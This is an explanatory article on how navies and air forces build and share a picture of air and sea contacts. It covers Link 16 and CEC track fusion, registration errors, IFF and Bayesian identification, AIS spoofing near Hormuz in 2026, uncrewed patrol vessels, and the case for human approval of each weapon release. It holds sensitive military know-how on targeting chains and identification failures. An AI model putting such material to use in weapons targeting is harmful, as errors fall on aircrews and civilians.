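Few radios can handle that load reliably. Bath calculates that a network should lose no more than 0.1 to 1% of its messages to keep the radios from limiting track quality. CEC terminals achieve their capacity by aiming narrow beams at each other in pairs, on a schedule that each terminal works out independently. Atomic clocks keep the terminals synchronized to within microseconds. When a connection breaks, the terminals all revise the schedule in the same way and route the data around the gap.

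The first shipboard sets of this equipment weighed about 4 tonnes, and the laboratory calculated that a set would have to weigh less than 250 kilograms to fit into the Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft.

In tests of CEC in 1994, five ships built a common picture in crowded air traffic off the US East Coast. Near Puerto Rico, the cruiser USS Anzio then fired at a target drone using radar data from another cruiser. That drone was an easy target at high altitude, and the testers had stopped the Anzio from reporting its own data so that it had to rely on the other ship. Later targets flew just above the sea behind heavy jamming, and the missiles still came within lethal range in almost all cases. The laboratory that ran the tests had also helped develop CEC.

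The Pentagon's test report for 2004, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, found that poor interoperability with combat systems and data links kept operators from getting the full benefit of CEC. A ship may receive tracks of the same aircraft through both CEC and Link 16, and its combat system has to recognise that they belong together. By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and land units carried CEC, according to a note on a reprint of Bath's article.

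Evidence for the newest versions is still limited. In *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, its report for the 2024 fiscal year, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) said it had too little data to judge CEC on three types of ship. One main aim of a test with a Zumwalt-class destroyer was to assess how well the network distributed data, but the testers could not do so because equipment on a supporting unit failed.

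### How one degree creates a second aircraft

Both designs need registration, the removal of position, heading and clock errors that make two platforms report different positions for the same object. If a ship's heading reference is off by 1 degree, every bearing it reports is off by 1 degree. A contact 100 kilometres away then appears about 1.7 kilometres to one side, and one 10 kilometres away appears about 170 metres to one side. The ship's reported positions may therefore match its neighbours' for nearby aircraft but not for distant ones.

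The distance test from the previous section shows how this creates a second track. Suppose two ships track the distant contact, and each reports a typical error of 300 metres in each direction. The variance of the gap in each direction is then 0.09 plus 0.09, or 0.18 square kilometres. With a gap of 1.7 kilometres, d² is about 16, well above the limit of 9.21, and the computer treats one aircraft as two. If each ship reported an error of 700 metres, d² would be about 3, and the tracks would match. A fused track with equal weights would then be about 850 metres from the aircraft. More accurate radars make registration more important, because a smaller error left out of the covariance is then enough to create a second track.

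Each kind of error displaces contacts in its own pattern, which helps to correct it. A wrong heading rotates all of a platform's contacts around it by the same angle, and a wrong position shifts them all by the same distance. A clock that is one second off displaces each contact along its course by the distance it travels in a second, which is large for a fast jet and zero for a hovering helicopter. A computer can compare contacts that both platforms have tracked, estimate the rotation, shift or delay that fits best, and subtract it. CEC's developers call this "gridlock", and the system does it continuously with local and remote measurements. But the computer has to know which tracks belong together before it can measure the error, and the error makes them harder to match.

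Link 16 terminals can correct part of the problem by timing each other's transmissions. According to the manual, if two platforms know their positions accurately, the others can work out their own. But this doesn't reveal when a radar antenna points 1 degree to the left of the direction recorded in the ship's computer.

CEC is more vulnerable to registration errors than the other design because it combines measurements from different platforms before there is a finished track. If these errors are larger than the track's uncertainty and the radars detect the target reliably, Bath prefers to let each radar build its own track first and match the tracks afterwards, because a single radar's errors are at least consistent with each other.

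### Does everyone need the same picture?

In 1998, the Pentagon started a programme to give all its services a Single Integrated Air Picture, in which every aircraft would have exactly one track and one number. Its engineers needed measures of how close a real picture came to this ideal:

- Completeness is the share of real aircraft that have a track.
- Clarity is the absence of duplicate tracks and of tracks that follow nothing.
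- Continuity describes how long an aircraft keeps the same track and number.
- Accuracy is how closely a track's position and velocity agree with the aircraft's.

Suppose there are ten aircraft in the area and twelve tracks on the screen. Nine of the aircraft are tracked, so completeness is 90%. Clarity is poor because two of those nine have a second track, making 11 tracks for nine aircraft, and the twelfth track also follows nothing. Someone who only counted the tracks would think there were two extra aircraft and wouldn't notice that one has no track. Continuity matters for orders because "engage track 4217" becomes dangerous if the number has moved to another aircraft.

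The programme's joint engineering office developed a common software model for the services to build into their own systems, but they did not adopt it across the force. The office had closed by the early 2010s. Researchers still use versions of its measures to score tracking software.

CEC's aim of giving the whole fleet an identical picture remains controversial. Its developers argued that a fleet needs one to coordinate dozens of missile launchers and interceptors. If two ships hold different tracks for the same attacker, both may fire at it, or each may leave it to the other. An identical picture also lets one ship use another's measurements as though they were its own.

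Others want each platform to keep its own picture and exchange only what the task requires, partly because radio capacity is limited and transmissions can be detected. Presa and Perkins (2017), in *Air Warfare Communication in a Networked Environment*, a study from a NATO-accredited air power centre, expect great benefits from better networks but caution that unrestricted communication does not solve every tactical problem. Users also need different kinds of track. Planning the launch of a long-range missile requires a heavily smoothed track, while matching the next radar measurement requires one that responds quickly to a turn. Bath therefore considers it a strength of CEC that each user can filter the raw measurements differently, so users who share the same data may still produce different tracks.

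When all units share an identical picture, any mistake in it also reaches all of them. In the 1978 exercise, the F-14A crews had a correct picture and the ship's controller had a false one, so a network that replaced the crews' picture with the controller's would have made things worse. Ships with modern networks can still fire at their own side. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

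Perfect agreement is hard to achieve anyway. If a message has a 1% chance of failing to reach each of four receivers, and the failures are independent, about 4% of messages miss at least one of them. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but now and then one will tip a pairing the other way on one ship. (Whether platforms can ever be sure that they agree over a failing link is a separate problem.)

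The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Platforms need a common track number, a common identity and a message identifying who is engaging an aircraft to avoid firing at it twice. These fit into a few short reports. Platforms need accurate measurements many times a minute to guide a missile with someone else's radar. This second task justifies CEC's cost for a handful of ships and radar aircraft that use each other's measurements to shoot, but it is a weak reason to give dozens of scouts the same picture.

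### Air combat with and without Link 16

The best-known evidence for sharing tracks comes from a trial the US Air Force ran in the mid-1990s at Congress's request. F-15 fighters flew more than 12,000 training sorties, in fights ranging from two against two to eight against sixteen. Some had Link 16 and voice radio, and the others had only voice. A radar aircraft directed both groups, and their opponents always relied on voice.

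| Conditions | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

The ratio improved by a factor of about 2.6 in both cases. Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005), at the American research institute RAND, tried to explain why in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*. Over the radio, a controller could pass on about three track updates in ten seconds, and each pilot had to turn the words into a mental map while listening for the next report. Link 16 showed the tracks on a screen. Pilots said this saved time, which they used to choose better attacks. Wingmen, who had mostly guarded their leaders, could now attack as well.

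The size of the trial makes it unlikely that the improvement was due to chance. The explanation is less certain because the trial did not record how pilots built up their awareness or made decisions. The researchers relied instead on interviews with two pilots, conversations with four others and a model of a single four-against-four encounter. In the model, a position report less than one second old scored 1, one between one and ten seconds old scored 0.25, and anything older scored 0. These weights largely determined how much better Link 16 looked.

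The Pentagon office that promoted network-centric warfare sponsored the study, and Garstka, who had helped write the theory, was its project monitor. This is a reason for caution about the finding that the theory explained the kill ratios, though not about the ratios themselves, which came from the Air Force. The ratios don't show how often pilots fired at the wrong aircraft. The trial also didn't compare Link 16 with CEC. The pilots described the benefit as more time to think, which may not carry over to an aircraft without a pilot.

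### What changes without a crew

Human operators correct some of the network's mistakes. Bath notes that when the screen shows one aircraft as two, operators often know from another source that there is only one, although such errors also weaken their trust in the picture. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to make this comparison, so its software has to detect the duplicate, or someone elsewhere has to do it over a link that may fail.

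Large numbers of aircraft can also strain the network's capacity. If 40 uncrewed aircraft each use one Link 16 slot every 2 seconds to report their own positions, they take up 20 of the 128 slots in each second before reporting any contacts. Different groups can use the same slots on separate channels, but then they don't receive each other's messages. CEC's planned successor, Increment II, is meant to support more platforms and extend to surface and electronic warfare, but according to DOT&E, the Navy was still writing the test plan for its first phase in 2024.

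Britain has tested a different arrangement, in which a cloud computing system fuses radar data from several aircraft. *Project SIREN*, a December 2025 account by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, describes the test. In May 2025, a team from Dstl, industry and two universities flew the aircraft off the east coast of Scotland and linked them to ground stations. The system produced a near real-time picture of the air and the sea. Dstl calls the test the first British demonstration of its kind and says the team took 15 months to get from concept to flight.

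SIREN shows that radars on several aircraft can feed one picture of this kind. Dstl gives no figures for accuracy, delay, duplicates or lost messages, so SIREN does not show how good the picture was. Dstl also doesn't say whether any of the aircraft were uncrewed. Fusing data in a cloud could suit small uncrewed aircraft because they would not have to carry the computers to do it, but they would need a link to receive the result.

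Another British project has the sensors do more of the processing. *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, a government guide, describes an open standard under which sensors use artificial intelligence to analyse their own data. Fusion software then combines the results and directs the sensors to where they are needed. Dstl, which developed SAPIENT, says the system became a British standard in July 2023 and is widely used in counter-drone systems. The standard makes it easier to combine sensors from different makers, and the sensors don't have to transmit all their raw data. As with finished tracks, though, the receiver may be unable to correct a sensor's mistakes.

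The drones at sea and the satellites in the 2026 simulations described earlier also sent selected data, but neither study tested a force in which some platforms are armed and links fail for long periods.

When one of the patrol's uncrewed aircraft loses its links, the network's design determines what track data the aircraft still has. Under Link 16, it keeps the tracks from its own sensors, but the positions it received from others go out of date within seconds. With CEC on board, it could keep updating the shared tracks, but only with its own measurements. If all the fusion happened in a cloud, it would lose the common picture immediately unless it also ran its own tracker.

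## How contacts in the air and at sea are identified

The patrol's contact is flying at a normal speed for an airliner, so operators and software need evidence beyond its track to tell whether it is an attacker.

In a 1995 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, quoted a definition of combat identification as "the means to positively identify friendly, hostile and neutral platforms". It is meant to prevent forces from shooting at their own side and to help them use weapons well. The US services already expected that no single device would be enough, and that coded radio questions and replies would be one part of a larger system.

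### Why a missing reply does not prove hostility

Early in the Second World War, British radar operators could see aircraft approaching but could not distinguish their own from German ones. European Security & Defence (2022) explains that the British solved this by fitting each of their aircraft with a transponder that detected the radar pulse and sent back a coded reply. Identification friend or foe (IFF) still works this way. An interrogator on a ship, an aircraft or a ground site sends a coded question, and a friendly platform's transponder replies. The current military version, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange. Airliners' transponders reply to air traffic controllers but cannot reply to the encrypted military question.

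A valid reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A silent contact may be an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, yesterday's codes, or an antenna blocked by its own wing during a turn. The warship's interrogator may also be faulty, in which case many friendly aircraft appear silent at the same time.

Some of these failures come from the design of the equipment. FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, listed the weaknesses of the older Mark XII system after 40 years of use: short range, overlapping replies, fading signals and interference from civil air traffic control. Mode 5 transponders wait a short, random time before replying, so replies from neighbouring aircraft are less likely to overlap. Mode 5 also has a "lethal interrogation". According to the US Navy, this lets a friendly platform keep its transmitters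 quiet except when answering it.

Early tests of the new system produced false targets, track swapping and reliability below the required level, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* reported for the 2014 fiscal year that equipment on a range of fighters, helicopters and other platforms worked together. But the testers also saw deficiencies when Patriot air defence batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system sent the interrogation signals, and they put the details in a classified assessment. The US Navy has since taken delivery of its 10,000th Mode 5 transponder and plans to fit them to nearly all its platforms, crewed and uncrewed, according to NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*. None of these sources reports how often a friendly aircraft fails to reply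 in combat, the figure an operator most needs.

### Other evidence about an aircraft

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly platform's own position report | A friend is at this place | A delay or position error can attach the report to the wrong track |
| Flight plan or airway | An airliner should be here now | Airliners divert, and military aircraft can also fly along airways |
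| Origin of the flight | The contact took off from a certain airfield | The track may have a gap or may have swapped with another |
| Radar or infrared signature | Size, engine or type of aircraft | The signature changes with the viewing angle |
| Radio and radar emissions | The type of equipment on board | The signal may come from a neighbouring aircraft, or there may be none |
| Behaviour | A possible purpose | The same turn or descent often has an innocent explanation |
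| Visual sighting | Type, markings and weapons | It needs short range, good visibility and time |

Much of this evidence identifies the type of aircraft but not which side it belongs to. Iran, for example, bought F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s, so for decades a radar signature that correctly identified an F-14 did not show which country was flying it. A contact's behaviour may indicate its purpose but gives little evidence of the type of aircraft, and people tend to interpret behaviour according to what they already expect.

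Visual sighting is often the most specific evidence. If a fighter on patrol is 50 kilometres from the contact and the two close at 500 metres a second, the fighter takes 100 seconds to reach it. That is a third of the time the warship has left, and the fighter then has to turn and fly alongside the contact.

### Combining the evidence

NATO has a standard method for putting such evidence together. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), an edition that a later one has since replaced, describes the types of source, the fusion of their data and the choice of an identity category. The method rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after a new observation:

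P(hostile | evidence) = P(evidence | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(evidence)

Here P(hostile) is the probability before the observation, and P(evidence | hostile) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the contact is hostile. P(evidence) is the probability of seeing it whatever the contact is. The computer first converts each report, such as a missing reply or a detected radar, into the probability of that report for each class of object. It then combines these probabilities from all sources.

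Suppose one contact in ten is hostile, hostile aircraft never reply to IFF, and all the others are friendly aircraft with transponders. The table gives the counts for 100 contacts.

| | Friends fail to reply 5% of the time | Friends fail to reply 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hostile contacts | 10 | 10 |
| Silent friendly contacts | 4.5 | 45 |
| Probability that a silent contact is hostile | 69% | 18% |

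The 5% column describes working equipment and the 50% column describes a fault, but in both cases the operator's screen shows a track without a reply. An operator who does not know about the fault will mistake a contact that is probably friendly for one that is probably hostile. The mistake comes from using the wrong failure rate, since the rule and the arithmetic are both correct.

The force could notice this by checking known contacts. If 40 friendly platforms are reporting their own positions over Link 16 and 20 of them do not reply to IFF, the failure rate is nearer 50% than 5%. This check needs a working network and enough friendly platforms nearby.

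An aircraft that does not reply is also less likely to be hostile where hostile aircraft are rare. If only one contact in a hundred is hostile, a contact that fails to reply has a 17% chance of being hostile, even with good equipment. Civil aircraft lower the figure further because they do not answer the encrypted question. With 10 hostile, 30 friendly military and 60 civil aircraft, and a 5% failure rate, about 72 of the 100 do not reply, and only 14% of those are hostile.

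Further evidence is easiest to add using odds. In the first example, the odds that the contact is hostile are 1 to 9 before it fails to reply. A hostile aircraft is 20 times as likely as a friendly one to stay silent, so the odds become 20 to 9, which is the 69% in the table. Now suppose the contact also matches a filed flight plan, as 40% of harmless aircraft but only 2% of hostile ones would. A harmless aircraft is 20 times as likely to match, so the odds return to 1 to 9.

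This multiplication is only valid if the sources fail independently. Suppose the warship and the control aircraft both question the contact and neither gets a reply. If the computer multiplies by 20 twice, the probability rises to 98%. But if a broken transponder caused the first silence, the second was certain to follow and adds no evidence. The same kind of double counting makes positions look too accurate, and the NATO standard has a chapter on fusing dependent sources.

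Some researchers prefer evidence theory, which lets a source support "friendly or neutral" without dividing that support between the two. This avoids some invented precision, but evidence theory has its own drawbacks, and a wrong failure rate would distort its results too.

Identification software can show what its answer depends on. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe a German prototype, based on a draft of the NATO standard, that recommends an identity for an aircraft and explains the recommendation. An operator who sees that a "69% hostile" rating rests only on a missing reply knows to check the interrogator, which the figure alone would give no reason to suspect.

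### Who may declare a contact hostile

Someone has to decide beforehand how high the probability must be before a track is labelled hostile, and that threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A commander who expects missiles may accept a lower threshold than one guarding a busy airway in peacetime. NATO forces also use intermediate labels, such as "suspect" and "assumed friend", when the evidence points one way but is not conclusive. A contact can also be labelled hostile for its behaviour alone, such as opening fire.

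The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a superseded edition of US doctrine, lists separate authorities to identify, commit and engage. Authority to identify covers labelling the track. Authority to commit covers sending a fighter towards the contact or assigning a missile unit to it, but not firing. The commander of the whole force normally appoints an area air defence commander, with regional and sector commanders below. These commanders can delegate the authority to identify to a ship or a control aircraft, and their plans state which criteria it must apply.

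How far down this authority should be delegated is a matter of judgement. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) calls for central control but execution at the lowest possible level. It warns that senior commanders who direct missions from a distance may fail in a fast-moving fight. However, a distant headquarters may have the flight plans when the ship has only a radar echo and no reply from the contact.

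Under "weapons tight", units may fire only at contacts identified as hostile, so whoever makes that identification comes close to deciding whether a weapon will be used, even without engagement authority. If an uncrewed aircraft's software identifies contacts and prior orders permit fire at hostile ones, the software in practice decides both which contacts are hostile and whether to fire.

### Ships that report themselves

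Most ships approach slowly enough that a commander at sea can send a helicopter to look at them. Small fast boats are an exception, because at 40 knots a boat first seen 10 kilometres away arrives in eight minutes.

Most vessels are civilian, and most of the larger ones broadcast their identity. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmits a ship's name, nine-digit identification number, dimensions, position, course, speed and voyage details by radio. International law requires merchant ships above a certain size to carry it, but warships are exempt. Receivers on ships, shore and satellites collect the messages, and anyone can follow them on public websites.

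AIS helps ships avoid collisions, but nobody verifies its messages before they are sent, and crews enter some of the data by hand. On 17 September, Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a daily bulletin from a maritime analytics company, listed an Indian cargo vessel as 275 metres long, the size of a large tanker. The letters MSV in the vessel's name usually stand for "mechanised sailing vessel", a type of wooden dhow that is much smaller, so the listed length is probably a typing error.

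To build the recognised surface picture, a computer matches AIS reports with radar tracks, much as it matches tracks from two platforms. When a report and a track match, the computer gives the track the ship's name from the report. A radar track without an AIS report may be a ship with its transmitter off or a boat too small to be required to carry one. An AIS report from a place where a working radar detects nothing suggests a false position.

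### Silent ships and false ships near Hormuz

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began in late February 2026, has made it hard to keep an accurate picture of shipping around the Strait of Hormuz. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that interference with satellite navigation caused these false tracks. The ships' equipment had received wrong positions and passed them on, without any deception by the crews. The website MarineTraffic noticed that the tracks did not fit the ships' reported headings. A maritime security centre counted more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in the area within a day, and the European Union's centre advised crews to rely more on radar and on what they could see.

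Other false reports were deliberate. After the United States began blockading Iranian ports in April, ships increasingly switched off AIS or sent "zombie" identities, according to Newsmax's *Ships 'Go Dark' in Hormuz* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. A zombie identity typically belongs to a ship that has been scrapped.

In late November, a tanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", appeared on MarineTraffic and seemed to leave the Gulf and pass the American blockade. Its name and position looked normal, but gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that it had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for its whole working life, had no record of an earlier voyage, and did not appear on several other tracking services. Satellite images showed no vessel making the reported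 movements, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Analysts suggested that Tehran might be sending a message, but nobody has established who transmitted the signal.

By then, the absence of an AIS signal no longer revealed much about a ship. *Ships go 'dark' in Hormuz as IRGC spurs high-stakes hide-and-seek at sea* (Hilotin, 2026) reported in May that commercial ships were hiding their positions to avoid attack. Over two weeks in August, about 80% of the traffic through the strait sailed with AIS off, according to the analytics firm Kpler, cited in *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (FleetLeaks, 2026). Many of the tankers with AIS off crossed at night near the coast of Oman, with US military support.

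Suppose 5% of ships carry banned cargo and all of them go dark by switching off AIS. By Bayes' rule, if 10% of all ships are dark, 50% of the dark ships are smugglers, but if 80% are dark, only about 6% of the dark ships are smugglers. A surveillance system that learned its rules in ordinary times would now flag mostly tankers that the US Navy is helping.

A reassuring report can be just as uninformative. If 95% of honest cargo ships and 90% of disguised ones broadcast a plausible cargo ship's identity, receiving one hardly changes the odds that the ship is honest. Contradictions are more useful, such as a name that does not fit the hull in a photograph or a position where there is no radar echo. An opponent can make one source wrong fairly easily, but making several wrong in a consistent way is harder, especially if they work on different physical principles.

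Turning off AIS therefore hides a ship from the public more than from a navy. It removes the easiest layer of public identification but leaves the ship exposed to radar and satellites (Sharma, 2026, *Dark Transits in Hormuz*). Satellite radar can detect a hull at night and through cloud, but the ship may have moved far by the next pass. At 15 knots, it covers about 170 kilometres in six hours. Optical images show more detail but need daylight and clear weather. Other satellites pick up a ship's navigation radar if the crew leaves it on.

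Patrol aircraft, some of them uncrewed, can inspect suspicious contacts. In July 2026, four nations signed a letter of intent to pursue a NATO purchase of the MQ-4C Triton, a high-flying uncrewed aircraft for maritime patrol and other surveillance, according to the manufacturer's statement in *MQ-4C Triton aircraft sought for NATO fleet from Northrop Grumman* (Taylor, 2026).

### What uncrewed vessels have added

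A small uncrewed vessel can watch the same water for weeks, while satellites pass over and aircraft have to return to base. The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in 2021 to bring uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence into its work around the Arabian Peninsula. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral Cooper, told Marine Technology News that the area, which stretches 5,000 miles from the Suez Canal to the northern Gulf, was perhaps too large for crewed vessels. By January 2023, the task force had run uncrewed vessels for more than 30,000 hours, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

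The gain comes largely from spreading radars out, because the horizon limits how far each one can detect a ship. A radar 5 metres above the water can detect a hull 20 metres high from about 28 kilometres, and one on a warship's mast at 25 metres can detect it from about 39. A warship with one uncrewed vessel on each side could therefore watch a line of up to 190 kilometres, compared with 78 alone. This fits Cooper's claim, in Naval News' *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet's Unmanned Vision*, that two such vessels give a warship a radar barrier 100 miles wide. He also called the network "Cooperative Engagement Capability on steroids", which overstates its capability, because the demonstration sent a surveillance picture to command centres, while CEC delivers measurements good enough to guide a missile.

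More recent results are mostly counts of activity. The Flexrotor, a small uncrewed aircraft, flew 94 sorties and more than 600 hours from six US ships, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The sorties averaged more than six hours, long enough to follow a ship from one watch to the next. The Navy does not report how many vessels the aircraft identified or how many of those identifications were correct.

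NATO began a similar effort, Task Force X, in the Baltic in early 2025, after worries about damage to seabed cables. *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) covered its first demonstration that February. *Task Force X-Baltic* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) reports that in a larger trial in June, more than 70 air, surface and underwater systems patrolled for three weeks and tracked hundreds of vessels a day. These included warships and Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers with obscure ownership that help it evade sanctions. The manufacturer Saildrone said its vessels, including four ten-metre Voyagers, helped find and follow them (Defense News, 2025).

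NATO Allied Command Transformation, which runs the project, reports that the systems were available 75% of the time for eight hours a day, and that the uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage with frigates. If the first figure means that three quarters of the systems worked during an eight-hour day, the fleet provided a quarter of full round-the-clock coverage. The cost comparison depends on what counts as comparable, since a frigate can also board a suspicious ship or defend itself. The trial showed that companies and navies from several countries could feed data into one operating picture at short notice. Again, there are no figures for false tracks or wrong identities.

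Eight NATO allies signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to build national fleets that NATO can task, and in June a second force, Task Force X-Arctic, set out for the High North to test uncrewed systems into 2027, according to The Citizen's *NATO launches Arctic task force as Russia warns of rising regional tensions* (2026). Sweden has ordered a year of surveillance from four Voyagers, a total of 1,440 vessel-days, according to MarineLink's *Saildrone Selected for Baltic Sea Maritime Domain Mission with Swedish Armed Forces*. Saildrone operates and maintains the vessels, and the Swedish forces receive the data.

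The Baltic trial took place in peacetime, but near Hormuz, Iran has tried to capture or destroy the vehicles that carry the sensors. It said in September 2026 that it had captured an American underwater vehicle, and its Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit a Saildrone, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). US forces later destroyed two Iranian boats whose crews, they said, were trying to seize another uncrewed vehicle. In Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute, says uncrewed systems are particularly well suited to surveillance, but that there is too little evidence so far that they have changed how navies strike.

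Task Force 59's vessels have nevertheless started to carry weapons. In June 2026, one of its Corsairs, a seven-metre uncrewed boat, picked up two American airmen from the sea after their helicopter crashed. In July, three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance facility in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The target was fixed, so the strike did not test whether such a boat can tell a hostile ship from a fishing vessel. In its *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026, the US Navy plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels" for both crewed and uncrewed units. How much a unit may do without asking headquarters will depend partly on how well it can sense its surroundings and work out what matters.

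## The case for a human commander approving each engagement

People who want a human commander to approve each engagement can accept the US Navy's planned Delegated Autonomy Levels for searching, tracking and steering, but not for firing. They argue that a platform should not fire until a person has considered that particular track and ordered the shot, however good the platform's sensors are.

The US Air Force has adopted this rule for its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly and fight under the direction of a crewed aircraft or a ground operator. Its press release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

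The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for human control on legal and ethical grounds. In a speech published in November, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called it "morally repugnant" for machines to select a target and take a life without human control and judgement (Al-Monitor, 2026). Many governments also want limits. In 2025, 39 states judged a draft text ready to be the basis for negotiations (ICRC, 2025), but a conference in November 2026 agreed only to keep talking for two more years.

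Those who hold this position differ in what they ask for. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. According to an ICRC (2026) working paper, it would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as warships, unlike a bridge that an army happens to use. Under such rules, a weapon could still attack a warship without anyone approving that shot. The Air Force's policy is stricter because it covers every weapon release, but it is a promise about one programme, and a later government could change it.

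### Why a person should decide

A commander often knows things that the track does not contain. His staff may have told him that a friendly aircraft with a dead radio is on its way home, or that a ceasefire starts in ten minutes. The ICRC argues that the law requires combatants to judge each attack in its specific context. A missing transponder reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when many friendly transponders are faulty. A commander who heard about the faults that morning can take them into account immediately, while software can do so only if it detects them or someone enters them. This advantage shrinks if the commander is far away and nobody has told him either.

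Weighing harm to civilians is a separate task. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the law as requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Suppose the patrol's contact is hostile, but an airliner is flying 10 kilometres behind it. The captain has to compare the danger to his crew with the risk that the missile misses and homes in on the airliner. Software may estimate both probabilities better than he can, but someone still has to decide how much risk to the passengers is acceptable. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gives an example from land warfare of a munition that searches for enemy radars and could dive onto one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

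Spoljaric told the Security Council that human judgement remains necessary for every attack, even if a system can apply the law of war precisely, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*, an Arabic news report. This argument does not depend on machines making more mistakes than people, so it would still apply if machines became more accurate. But if software one day shot down fewer airliners than commanders do, anyone who judges by results would ask why more passengers should die so that a person can make the decision.

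Another argument is that a person can call an attack off. Gisel points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires, and that the weapon may not recognise the change. A contact in the air may turn for home or finally answer the radio. Approving each engagement also keeps the time between decision and effect short. If a missile hits 35 seconds after the captain's approval, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers less than 9 kilometres in that time. When permission is given before a three-hour mission, the whole situation may have changed by the time of the attack.

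Approval also identifies someone who must answer for the result. The ICRC holds that upholding moral responsibility requires human agency in decisions to use force, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons erode accountability for violations. After a wrong shot, investigators can ask the captain what he saw, what he knew and why he gave the order. If the aircraft had fired under prior orders, they would have to divide responsibility among the person who wrote the orders, the programmers and whoever sent the aircraft out. But a captain who approved a shot based on a false track can answer only for how he used the information he had. The draft rules that the ICRC (2026) supports therefore also require autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, so that investigators can reconstruct what the machine contributed.

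### The patrol's engagement, step by step

Suppose all the patrol's links work and the warship's captain holds engagement authority. The times in the table are invented, but the distances follow from the contact's speed of 250 metres a second.

| Time since detection | Distance from warship | Step | Who or what acts | What people on the warship see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:20 | 75 to 70 km | Detection | The uncrewed aircraft's radar and software | A new symbol with a track number |
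| 0:20 to 1:30 | 70 to 52 km | Identification | An identification officer, with software | Speed, height and route; no coded reply, no matching flight plan, no answer to radio warnings |
| 1:30 to 1:45 | 52 to 49 km | Nomination | Software suggests a shooter; a tactical officer proposes the engagement | The track, the proposed aircraft and missile, and other traffic nearby |
| 1:45 to 2:15 | 49 to 41 km | Approval | The captain | The same display, the evidence for the identity and the officers' advice |
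| 2:15 to 2:20 | 41 to 40 km | Release | The uncrewed aircraft's software, on the captain's order | A report that the missile has left |
| 2:20 to 2:50 | 40 to 32 km | Possible abort | The captain or the tactical officer | The updated track and any late evidence |

Nomination means proposing a particular track for engagement, usually with a particular weapon. It narrows the options the captain considers. If the software suggests firing a particular missile at a track, he will probably consider whether to fire it, and may never consider sending an aircraft closer to look.

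People act in four of the six steps, but none of them sees the contact itself. The captain sees a symbol that may combine reports from several platforms, and it already includes any mistake in matching those reports to contacts. If the software has turned one aircraft into two tracks, he may approve two engagements. The track number could also shift to another aircraft after he approves. To guard against this, the order can include the contact's position and the time, so the uncrewed aircraft can check that it is following the same object before it fires.

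Whether a commander can abort an engagement after launch depends on the missile. Some missiles receive course corrections in flight, and their makers can design them to also accept an order to turn away or self-destruct. A missile that has switched to its own radar for the last few seconds of flight may no longer accept that order.

The captain has time to spare. If he wants to stop the contact at least 20 kilometres from his ship, the missile has to hit within 220 seconds of the first detection. The missile's flight takes 30 seconds and the order takes 5, so he could wait until 185 seconds (3:05) to approve, instead of approving at 2:15. He can use the extra 50 seconds for another radio call or to ask the control aircraft's crew what they see.

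### Keeping authority or passing it on

The captain holds engagement authority because an air defence commander above him has delegated it. A commander who wants to keep that authority can put his units under "weapons hold". This makes sense in peacetime or near a busy airway, where one wrong shot could start a war or kill hundreds of passengers. But the captain must then also consult the commander before each engagement. If that took 60 seconds, it would use more than all the time the captain has to spare.

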